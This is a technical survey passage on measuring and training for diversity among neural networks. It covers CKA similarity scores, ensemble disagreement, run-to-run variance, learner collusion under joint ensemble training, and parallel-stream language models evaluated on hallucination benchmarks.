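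Noise in the weights is different. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where W₁X is the hidden activity over the training inputs X. An error in a second-layer weight does more damage when the activity it multiplies is large, and an error in the first layer does more damage when the second layer's weights are large. Consider a single hidden unit with activity a and outgoing weight b, where the output ab must equal 1. Setting both to 1 gives a cost of 2, whereas an activity of 10 and a weight of 0.1 give 100.01. Irrelevant activity with a squared size of 9 would add 9 to the cost and contribute nothing to the output.

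The most robust networks therefore drop irrelevant activity and balance the two layers. Their hidden representations can differ only by rotations and reflections, so two of them trained on the same data would have a CKA of 1 on that data. Networks with the smallest possible weights also have hidden representations that are unique up to rotations and reflections, but these generally differ from those of the most robust networks. Two networks with the same function can therefore score below 1 if one is the most robust and the other has the smallest weights.

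Braun and colleagues checked these conclusions in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. They reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with outgoing weights of zero, none of which changes the output. These altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, although those with duplicated units lost it more slowly than the other altered networks because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

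This gives some reason to trust similarity scores for ordinary networks. Weight decay favours small weights, and Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations. Weight decay would also penalise large irrelevant shifts, but its strength is fixed, so a diversity term with a large enough coefficient could outweigh it.

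### Evidence that similarity does track behaviour

The most systematic test of how informative these scores are about ordinary networks is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures. One of its six tests uses groups of ten networks that differ only in their random seeds. For each pair, it compares the similarity of the last hidden layers with the difference between the outputs, measured either by how far the predicted probabilities diverge or by how often the predicted labels differ.

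In the three highlighted examples, CKA's rank correlation with the divergence of the probabilities was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for the language model BERT and 0.30 for an image classifier, all in the expected direction. These correlations are moderate, and the graph example is CKA's best result among ten combinations of graph network and dataset. Across those ten, its correlation with disagreement ranged from −0.21 to 0.53 and averaged about 0.15, and only three of the ten correlations were statistically significant. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates two tables of pairwise similarities, averaged about 0.25.

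Networks that differ only in their seeds are usually quite alike, so this is a demanding test. CKA did much better when the networks had learned from different features. Klabunde and colleagues planted artificial clues to the label in the training data and varied their reliability, so that some networks learned to rely on them more than others. CKA grouped the image classifiers perfectly, and did the same for the highlighted graph network, but it did poorly on BERT. Over all six tests, it ranked first of the 24 measures for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, and no measure was best everywhere.

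Similarity also predicts some aspects of how language models behave together. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. They measured each pair's CKA on ordinary text, averaged over all combinations of layers, and had the models play four games of cooperation or coordination. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the lowest to the highest similarity observed.

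Pairs also worked together on stories, haiku, short biographies and the benefits of a holiday. On these tasks, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses, with no clear trend in quality. One would hope for this pattern from a measure of diversity.

Potter and colleagues tested whether CKA merely identifies models of the same family or of similar ability. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of cooperation after they controlled for family, shared tokenizer, difference in size and whether the two models were identical. The main results also held when they controlled for the gap in the models' scores on a general knowledge test. When they controlled for how differently the two models played, similarity still predicted success in two of three games with numerical choices. It no longer had a significant effect in the third, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average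 number.

Overlap in training data can't be measured directly for these models, so it could still explain both the similarity and the cooperation. If it does, CKA would be a useful sign of that overlap. Neither this experiment nor *ReSi* trained any network to change its score, so their results are compatible with those of Davari and colleagues.

### CKA as a training target

Some attempts to train for low similarity have worked. *Exploring new ways* (2023) describes networks trained so that linear regression on an existing network's inner layer could not predict their features. This reduced the consistency between the two networks' errors by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but that was enough to make their ensemble more accurate than one of independently trained networks. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* reports better uncertainty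 estimates and better detection of images unlike the training data.

Yunis provides the most detailed comparison, starting with a method that doesn't use CKA. After one network is trained, the method finds the strongest directions in its weight matrices and prevents the next network from using them. Yunis tested it on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, always 0 with a car or 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, but ordinary networks use only the digit. After many rounds, the new networks used the photograph. Swapping the car for a truck, which at first made almost no difference, now caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures.

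The method didn't carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 classifiers on ten classes of ImageNet and tested linear probes on CIFAR-100, whose images and classes differ from those used in training. Blocking directions gave almost no improvement over an ensemble of networks trained independently from different random weights. CKA between members was also about the same as in the independent ensemble, so in this case it correctly reflected the method's failure to make them more diverse.

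Yunis then penalised the CKA between members directly.

| Trained on ImageNet, probed on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Random ensemble | 29.8% |
| Ensemble with blocked weight directions | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with CKA penalty | 35.7% |

The gain of about six points is much larger than the variation between runs, which was less than half a point for either ensemble. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Yunis searched over layers and penalty strengths and reported the best setting, while a random ensemble has no such settings. Still, the result is good evidence that a CKA penalty can create functional diversity.

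For language, Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple children's stories and measured their cross-entropy (lower is better) on Simple English Wikipedia. The plain CKA penalty didn't help, so Yunis tried several variants. One penalised only the most similar pair of layers, in case the networks were moving the same features to a different layer. Others averaged the tokens of each text before computing CKA, or treated every token as a separate input. Another projected the activations onto new random directions at every step, which should make the penalty harder to satisfy using only a few coordinates.

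When these failed too, Yunis turned to the outputs. Negative correlation learning rewards each new member for predicting differently from an earlier one, either over the whole vocabulary or only in the probability of the correct token. Two other approaches left the task the same but gave more weight to tokens that an earlier member had got wrong or had been uncertain about.

| Method | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
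| --- | --- |
| Random ensemble | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| CKA, most similar layers only | 7.71 ± 0.02 |
| CKA, tokens averaged | 7.72 ± 0.03 |
| CKA, every token separate | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| CKA, random projections | 7.71 ± 0.05 |
| Different outputs, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Different outputs, squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Different outputs, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
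| More weight on errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| More weight on the largest errors only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on uncertain tokens | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
| More weight on the most uncertain tokens only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

No version of the CKA penalty beat the random ensemble. The output-based methods were at most 0.03 better, which Yunis doesn't count as a significant difference. Ensembles trained with more weight on the most uncertain tokens score 7.65 in one of the thesis's comparisons and 7.68 in another, so a gap of 0.03 means little. Yunis also tried weighting the members differently for each token, depending on their uncertainty or their distance from the ensemble's average. This gave 7.69 and 7.67, compared with 7.68 for equal weights.

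The test may be part of the problem, because all these models are very poor at predicting Wikipedia. A cross-entropy of 7.68 means that the ensemble typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200. Larger models trained on broader text might respond differently to the same penalties.

Still, Yunis found evidence that the CKA penalty had lowered the language models' similarity scores without making the models functionally different. For each layer, Yunis also computed the CKA between the members' gradients, which show how the task loss would respond to changes in the activations. The penalty lowered the similarity of both activations and gradients in the image classifiers. In the language models, it made the activations dissimilar, but the gradients stayed as similar as in a random ensemble. CKA between gradients has the same weaknesses as any other CKA score, but training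 was less likely to distort it because the penalty didn't act on it directly.

Yunis's explanation is that an image classifier with few classes has spare capacity for different features. A language model needs much more of its capacity for the task, and rearranging its activations is easier than finding another good way to predict text. Comparing outputs avoids this problem, since members with different outputs must compute different functions. But Yunis suspects that the output-based methods failed because they can't distinguish different correct answers from different mistakes.

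## Ensemble disagreement and what it is made of

Ensemble disagreement depends only on the networks' outputs, so the rearrangements of hidden representations that distort CKA can't inflate it. For classifiers, it is the share of inputs on which two members give different answers (the disagreement rate), averaged over all pairs in a larger ensemble. For regression, where each output is a number, it is the average squared distance of the members' outputs from their mean (the spread). Neither measure requires labels.

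The disagreement rate depends only on each member's top class, so it can miss large differences, as *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) points out. Suppose two members classify an image as a cat or a dog, and they give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. They agree, although one is much more confident. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, they would disagree despite nearly identical outputs. The paper also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is about 0.063 for the first pair and 0.0002 for the second.

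### Member error minus diversity

For squared error, there is an exact relation between the spread and the accuracy of an ensemble, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let y be the target, fⱼ the prediction of member j, and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error is (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), and its square is

(fⱼ − y)² = (fⱼ − f̄)² + 2(fⱼ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

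Now average over the members. The distances fⱼ − f̄ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears, and rearranging gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fⱼ − y)² − average of (fⱼ − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus their diversity. Suppose the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Each member is 2.5 away from the average prediction of 10.5, so the diversity is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which equals the squared error of the average prediction, (10.5 − 10)².

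Krogh and Vedelsby conclude that "We want the networks to disagree!", but only if the individual errors don't increase. Without that condition, diversity can rise without any benefit:

| Predictions (target 10) | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.5 and 10.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 and 13 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 20.5 | 100.25 | 100 | 0.25 |

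Here, any increase in diversity raises member error by the same amount. Networks that train together can learn to increase their diversity this way, which *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) calls learner collusion.

The formula also implies that diversity can't exceed the average member error, because the ensemble's error can't be negative. If the spread on some input is large, the members must therefore be badly wrong there on average, but they can also have a small spread because they all make the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training examples for five networks that were learning a square wave. At each step, they searched 800 random inputs for the one with the largest spread and added it to the training set. The ensemble ended up significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen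 examples, so disagreement can be useful even when it is only used to find errors.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the same identity to infer agreement from error. For an ensemble of two models, the diversity is a quarter of the squared difference between their predictions. So if averaging the two would barely reduce the error, they must nearly agree, however bad they are. In one of their examples, a learner draws models from a pool in which almost all are useless and a very rare one is perfect, then fits the best combination of its draws. Two learners that each draw only a few models will usually both have a high error and make almost the same predictions.

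### Classification and other losses

Jeffares and colleagues extend the idea to other losses by defining diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble loss. For squared error, this difference is again the members' spread around the ensemble's output. For any twice-differentiable loss, they show that it is still a kind of spread around that output, weighted by the curvature of the loss.

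In classification, this diversity can depend on which class is correct. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose two members put the probability that an image shows a cat at 0.9 and 0.3, which average to 0.6. If it is a cat, the average member loss is 0.65 and the ensemble loss is 0.51, so the diversity is the difference, 0.14. If it is a dog, the losses are 1.33 and 0.92, and the diversity is 0.41, although the predictions haven't changed. Wood, Mu and colleagues show in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) that this dependence disappears if the ensemble combines its members' probabilities by a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. The diversity is then 0.24 in both cases.

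When members vote, disagreement can make the ensemble's error higher than the average member's. Suppose two of three members classify a picture correctly. The vote is right, so voting reduces the error from the members' average of 1/3 to 0. If only one member is correct and the other two choose the same wrong class, the vote is wrong, and voting increases the error from 2/3 to 1. Two of the three pairs disagree in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that when error is measured by counting wrong classifications, the gain from combining members depends on the labels, whatever the combination rule. The disagreement rate doesn't use labels, so it can't determine that gain.

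They conclude that diversity is one side of a trade-off and that maximising it is a mistake. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100, but the ensembles of larger networks performed better because each member was much stronger.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, which tested over 1,000 ensembles built from 304 independently trained image classifiers. Among ensembles with equally good members, the more diverse ones, which mixed different architectures, did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Among ensembles of decision trees, by contrast, the most diverse performed best.

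### The accuracy ceiling, and noise beneath it

Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, because at least one of them is wrong wherever their answers differ. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%, and they reach 10% only if they never fail on the same input. A disagreement rate of 20% requires an average error of at least 10%. Ranking ensembles by disagreement alone therefore tends to favour those with less accurate members.

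One remedy, used in *Deep Ensembles* (2019), is to plot disagreement against accuracy, along with the disagreement that random predictions would produce at each level of accuracy. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) instead divides disagreement by the error rate, because random predictions would otherwise count as the most diverse. The division made no significant difference in that paper's experiments.

Dividing disagreement by the error rate doesn't correct for added noise. If two identical binary classifiers each have 10% of their outputs flipped independently at random, they disagree whenever exactly one output flips, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of inputs. If the original classifier had an error of 5%, each noisy copy has an error of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%. The ratio of disagreement to error rises from 0 to about 1.3, although neither copy can do anything new.

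The usual check, whether the ensemble beats its members, is also misleading here. A majority vote among three such copies is wrong on about 7.5% of inputs, compared with 14% for a single copy, but only because voting removes some of the noise. The original classifier is still better than the ensemble, with an error of 5%.

Noise can still help if it is added before further training. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) makes several copies of a network, perturbs the weights of each, and trains them further. On CIFAR-10, the members disagreed slightly more than those of a Snapshot Ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy improved, although each member was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. A likely reason is that the further training repaired most of the damage from the noise but left the copies with different learned functions.

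### Why disagreement is close to test error

By the ceiling argument, two networks with the same error rate could have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero to twice that error rate. In practice, the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate data. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the two rates nearly match even for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The table shows that paper's averages for ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

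| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

One can therefore estimate a network's error without any labels, by training a second copy and comparing the two.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. In a task with two classes, cats and dogs, training runs are calibrated as a group if, among all the pictures that a share q of runs call cats, a share q really are cats. Two random runs disagree on such a picture with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). A random run is wrong if it answers "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog, which also has probability 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.8, both are 32%. The true label behaves like the answer of one more run, so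 a network disagrees with another run as often as with the label.

The proof doesn't depend on where the randomness comes from. Jiang and colleagues note that it also covers a single calibrated network that samples each answer from its own predicted probabilities. Two sets of answers from that network would differ as often as its answers are wrong, even though the network has only one way of solving the task. So if two networks each have a 5% error rate and disagree on 5% of inputs, their disagreement is no evidence that they learned different strategies, though it doesn't show that they learned the same one.

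In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) tested the calibration argument by training 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on inputs where the classifiers disagreed more. It was also worse on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Checking calibration requires labels, which could instead be used to measure the error directly. The error still rose almost linearly with disagreement in their tests, so the empirical pattern is better supported than the calibration argument used to explain it.

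They also stress that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty. Some of that is uncertainty about which model is right, and some comes from inputs that are ambiguous for any model. If a blurred photograph could equally be a cat or a dog, calibrated runs will split evenly on it, whatever strategies they use.

### Variation between runs

Repeated training runs also differ in their overall accuracy, which can look like evidence that some runs found a better solution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some runs exceeded 95%.

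The best runs scored higher by luck. When Jordan split the test set in half and picked the top quarter of runs on one half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that testing every run on unlimited new pictures would give a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

Calibration predicts most of the variation on a finite test set. On a picture that a share q of runs call a cat, whether a given run is right is like a coin toss with variance q(1 − q). The expected error on such pictures is 2q(1 − q), so the variance is half the error. If the tosses for different pictures are independent, the accuracy on n pictures has variance

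error rate / (2n).

With an error of 5% and 10,000 pictures, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it fitted the measured variation with an R² of 0.996.

The independence assumption also held closely. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five pairs of pictures in the test set deviated from independence by more than 2%.

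The near-independence of errors across runs is better evidence about their strategies than the disagreement rate is. If half the runs recognised animals by shape and the other half by background, those using background would tend to fail together on pictures with misleading backgrounds. The near-independence makes such a sharp split unlikely for this task, though it can't rule out many small differences.

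Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and unfamiliar data. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated true standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Among 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the same estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. So runs that perform almost identically on familiar inputs can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar ones. Jordan doesn't know why, but differences in learned strategy are a plausible explanation.

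*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), a follow-up by Jordan, reproduced the main result. Over 10,000 runs with several settings, the true variance was always at most a fifth of the variance on the test set. Averaging each network's predictions over altered copies of each image reduced the test-set variance but worsened calibration, as expected if calibration causes the variance.

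Before claiming that two networks work differently, researchers should therefore measure how much two runs of the same recipe differ. They often skip this step. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reviews recent papers arguing that reinforcement learning changes a language model's internals and finds none that compares the change with the variation between repeated runs. That variation can be large. The paper cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose in which features extracted from identical data with different random seeds overlapped by only about 30%.

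## What happens when networks are trained to disagree

The loss of an ensemble equals the average loss of its members minus their diversity, but the standard way to train an ensemble of neural networks ignores the diversity. Each member trains alone, and the averaging comes only afterwards. Jeffares and colleagues compare this recipe with the alternatives by giving diversity a weight, β, in the training objective:

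objective = average member loss − β × diversity.

By the relation above, this is the same as

objective = (1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss.

With β = 0, each member learns independently of the others. With β = 1, only the loss of the average prediction counts, so the ensemble learns like one large network. This joint training usually does worse than independent training, even though it minimises the loss by which people judge the ensemble.

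### How two correct members become diverse

Learner collusion raises member error and diversity by the same amount. If the target is 10 and two members that both predict 10 shift to 5 and 15, both quantities rise from 0 to 25 while the ensemble's squared error stays at 0. The effect on the objective depends on β:

| β | Both predict 10 | 5 and 15 | 0 and 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
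| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −2.5 | −10 |

Below 1, collusion has a cost, although the cost shrinks as β rises. At 1 it is free. Gradient descent on this objective moves member j in proportion to

(1 − β)(y − fⱼ) + β(y − f̄),

where y is the target, fⱼ is the member's prediction and f̄ is the average. When β = 1, only the error of the average matters, so nothing pulls members at 5 and 15 back to 10. Nothing pushes them further apart either.

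When the weight on diversity is above 1, the objective rewards collusion and has no lower bound, because the members can keep moving apart indefinitely. Jeffares and colleagues prove this for any loss that can grow without limit, including the cross-entropy used in classification. In an ensemble of two classifiers, one member can give the correct class a probability ever closer to zero while the other gives it a probability near one. The first member's loss grows without limit, but the average probability stays near one half, so the ensemble's loss stays near 0.69.

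For squared error, they also show that training with a given β is equivalent to training each member towards a target that overshoots the true one to make up for the ensemble's current error. If the ensemble predicts 9 and the true target is 10, each member's target is 11 when β is 0.75 and 19 when β is 0.99. The overshoot grows without limit as β approaches 1, which may explain why diversity rises so abruptly there.

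### Signs of collusion in trained ensembles

Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks, trained on four regression datasets with β between 0 and 1. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose sharply as β approached 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. In those cases, the members' predictions were much further from each other than their average was from the true values.

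To find out how much of this diversity came from constant shifts, they computed each member's average offset from the ensemble over the test inputs and subtracted it. The offsets add up to zero, so subtracting them doesn't change the ensemble's predictions. At β = 1, this correction typically removed about half of the diversity. If the members in the example predicted 5 too little and 5 too much on every input, it would remove all of their diversity. Some of the remaining half could still be collusion, because members can also shift in directions that vary from input to input.

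They also removed a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time. If the member that predicts 15 is removed, the average falls to 5 and the ensemble is badly wrong. The trained ensembles had the same weakness near β = 1, where removing members raised the error sharply. At lower values, removing members made little difference.

Collusion doesn't always hurt the ensemble, since the shifts could also cancel on new data. On a dataset about Facebook posts, the test error barely changed despite the extra diversity. Jeffares and colleagues think a single feature contains nearly all the predictive information in that dataset, so real diversity wouldn't have helped either.

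Joint training did hurt performance on image classification. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between test loss and training loss grew much larger for jointly trained ensembles than for independently trained ones. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Independent training also gave higher accuracy with the other seven architectures or sizes tested, by 4.2 points (three ResNet-34s) to 13.6 points (five SqueezeNets).

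Collusion may not explain the whole difference. The jointly trained ensembles also fitted the training data more slowly, so the joint objective may be harder to optimise. An older explanation, that all members receive identical gradients under joint training, applies only when the ensemble averages raw scores. Joint training still does badly when the ensemble averages probabilities, even though the members' gradients then differ.

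One remedy is to leave out a random part of the ensemble in each training step, so that members can't consistently cancel each other's shifts. When Jeffares and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, diversity fell considerably, as expected if collusion had inflated it, but the ensemble didn't improve overall. Each member saw less data because it was left out of some steps, and the members became weaker.

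A moderate β is a more promising compromise. In most of the experiments, the damage appeared only when β was near 1. For ensembles of very small convolutional networks, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate β, so some pressure towards diversity helped.

### Small networks gain and large ones lose

Abe and colleagues studied how the effect of such pressure depends on the size of the networks. They trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four members each, and varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged diversity. They used four measures of diversity:

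- the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct class;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member and the average of the others;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence among all the members together;
- the diversity term of the β-weighted objective.

The small networks were LeNet and ResNet-8, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG and DenseNet. The table shows how often each kind of pressure raised or lowered accuracy by more than the usual variation among ordinary ensembles.

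| Networks and pressure | Helped | No clear change | Hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, diversity encouraged | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Small, diversity discouraged | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Large, diversity encouraged | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Large, diversity discouraged | 24% | 50% | 26% |

Another tally in the same paper gives 73% instead of 78%, which doesn't affect the pattern. For small networks, the choice of measure mattered a good deal. Encouraging variance helped all 20 of the small ensembles, but encouraging divergence from the average of the others helped only 10 of 23 and hurt 11.

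On ImageNet, they trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with the β-weighted objective. Accuracy was 71.5% for independent training, 71.1% with β = 0.5 and 70.2% with β = 0.9. These losses are much smaller than the 5.4-point loss Jeffares and colleagues reported at β = 1, although the two set-ups differ in other ways. A slightly negative β, which discourages diversity, gave 71.4%.

The effect of training networks to disagree seems to shift gradually from helpful to harmful as the networks get larger. On tabular land-cover data, pressure towards diversity steadily improved ensembles of the smallest networks, which had two layers of 32 units, and steadily harmed ensembles of the largest, which had eight layers of 1,024 units. With eight layers of 512 units, moderate pressure helped and strong pressure hurt.

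The more than 1,000 mixed ensembles described earlier also gained less from diversity than from stronger members. To see how this depends on size, Abe and colleagues made the members of ordinary ResNet ensembles gradually wider or deeper. The ensembles kept improving, at first through greater diversity and later through better members, even as diversity fell. In simpler models trained on handwritten digits, diversity peaked at about the size where a model could first fit all its training data. The same explanation probably applies to the ResNets, but that point is harder to locate for them.

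### Why confident, correct predictions suffer

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large networks to what happens to predictions that are already right. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. Neither probability can exceed 1, so the two have almost no room to move in opposite directions. If one drops to 0.58, the average is at most 0.79, and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.02 to at least 0.24. When members are already this confident and right, a large increase in diversity necessarily makes the ensemble worse.

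If both members instead give the correct class a probability of 0.5, they can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the average. The ensemble's loss stays at 0.69 while the diversity rises from 0 to about 0.09. That shift alone is collusion, but when predictions are uncertain or wrong, the members can also differ in useful ways, such as when one learns a feature that corrects the other's mistakes.

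Large image classifiers make many confident, correct predictions. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9 on about 55% of test images, and it was right on about 95% of those. Small networks make fewer such predictions, so encouraging diversity hurts their performance less.

Training for diversity also makes networks disagree on inputs that an ordinary ensemble gets right. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which diversity-trained ensembles varied most, and found that an ordinary ensemble had classified most of them correctly. The stronger the pressure to disagree, the more of these highly diverse predictions fell on images that the ordinary ensemble got right. This happened with small networks too, so better-placed diversity doesn't explain why they gain from the training. Restricting the pressure to mistakes would require knowing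 in advance which predictions on new data are wrong, and with that knowledge one could correct them directly.

If the explanation is right, large networks should also be harmed less by training that encourages diversity when their outputs have no upper limit. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large image classifiers with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and 12 of 16 ensembles improved when diversity was encouraged. This is good evidence that size itself isn't the problem. However, squared error doesn't make a diversity objective safe, because networks that can overshoot can also collude easily, as the regression experiments near β = 1 show.

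A second check, using label smoothing, gave a less clear result. Label smoothing trains a classifier towards less extreme probabilities, which should leave more room for harmless variation. It reduced the damage from encouraging diversity but didn't eliminate it.

None of this explains why discouraging diversity sometimes helps large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that it reduces random variation between members in the same way as making the networks larger would, but they did not test this.

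### Parallel streams inside one language model

The most favourable recent result concerns a single language model with several parallel streams. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar run a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to eight times side by side on the same text and combine the final activations before predicting the next word. The streams share the model's 495 million frozen weights and differ only in small trained additions: 48 extra tokens placed before the text and a set of low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices that adjust a layer's output. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, meaning unsupported or false claims.

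Training adds the Barlow Twins loss for each pair of streams, with the two streams in place of two views of a photograph. The loss penalises the size of C − I, where C is the matrix of correlations between the two streams' units and I is the identity matrix. This is an odd choice for making streams differ, because it rewards agreement between matching units. The penalty is zero only if matching units are perfectly correlated, which makes the two standardised streams copies of each other.

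The penalty can still push streams apart in practice, because C has 896 entries for matching units and about 802,000 for non-matching ones. Unrelated streams have a squared penalty of 896, one for each matching pair. Copies have no penalty on matching pairs, but every correlation between different units of the same stream adds to their total. If those correlations typically exceed about 0.033 in size, unrelated streams have the lower penalty. In the experiment, adding the penalty to streams with separate adapters made them less alike.

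To measure this, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar square the cosine between two streams' activation vectors, average over pairs and inputs, and take the square root. They call the result, D, a diversity index, but it falls as diversity rises, from 1 if the streams have collapsed into one to 0 if they are all at right angles to each other.

### The bound and its best number of streams

Their theory starts from the earlier formula for the variance of an average of P correlated errors, σ²((1 − ρ)/P + ρ). It treats each stream as the correct representation plus noise, and a hallucination as an output error above some tolerance δ. Under several assumptions about the network, the average correlation ρ is at most C\*D, where C\* is a constant. A standard inequality then limits the probability of a hallucination to

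A/(A + δ²/σ²), where A = (1 − C\*D)/P + C\*D.

When δ² equals σ², one stream has a bound of 0.5, and four streams have a bound of 0.2 if C\*D is 0 and about 0.38 if it is 0.5. If C\*D is 1, the bound stays at 0.5 for any number of streams, as expected if they all make the same errors.

The theory also predicts a best number of streams if the correlation rises as streams are added. Suppose ρ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 with each extra stream. The variance of the average is then 0.53σ² for two streams, 0.36σ² for four and 0.43σ² for eight. Four streams are better than two because they average out more noise, but with eight, the higher correlation outweighs that advantage.

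Chakrabarti and Balachundhar report that the bound fits the measured results with an R² of 0.943, using measured values of D and only two free parameters, C\* and δ²/σ². This is weaker support than the R² suggests, because the fit places each benchmark's results by their distance from that benchmark's own best number of streams, which partly builds in a peak in the middle. On one benchmark about summaries, differences in D explained only 24% of the variation in scores.

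Fitting C\* also means that the result tests the shape of the curve, not the bound itself. In the theory, C\* is at least κ², where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the rest of the network stretches any direction. The main four-stream model has a D of 0.41, so the bound can guarantee a benefit only if κ is below about 1.6, and κ is usually much larger in real networks.

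### What the streams gained

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar report an average gain of 14.6% across six hallucination benchmarks, with a maximum of 25.6%. These figures use the best number of streams for each benchmark, which was four for the three HaluEval tests, eight for MemoTrap and two for TruthfulQA. The table compares four streams on every benchmark with a single stream that has the same number of trainable weights. Higher scores are better.

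| Benchmark | One stream | Four streams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.341 | 0.451 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.394 | 0.502 |
| MemoTrap | 0.629 | 0.635 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | 0.245 | 0.262 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | 0.399 | 0.416 |
| Natural Questions | 0.065 | 0.059 |
| TriviaQA | 0.191 | 0.172 |
| PopQA | 0.110 | 0.106 |

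Most of the improvement is on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect hallucinations in a text. If the two possible answers are equally common, guessing would score 0.5, so the model may have gone from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The percentages are relative gains in score, not reductions in the error rate. The 25.6% gain on summaries is a rise from 0.400 to 0.502, which reduces the share of wrong answers by 17%.

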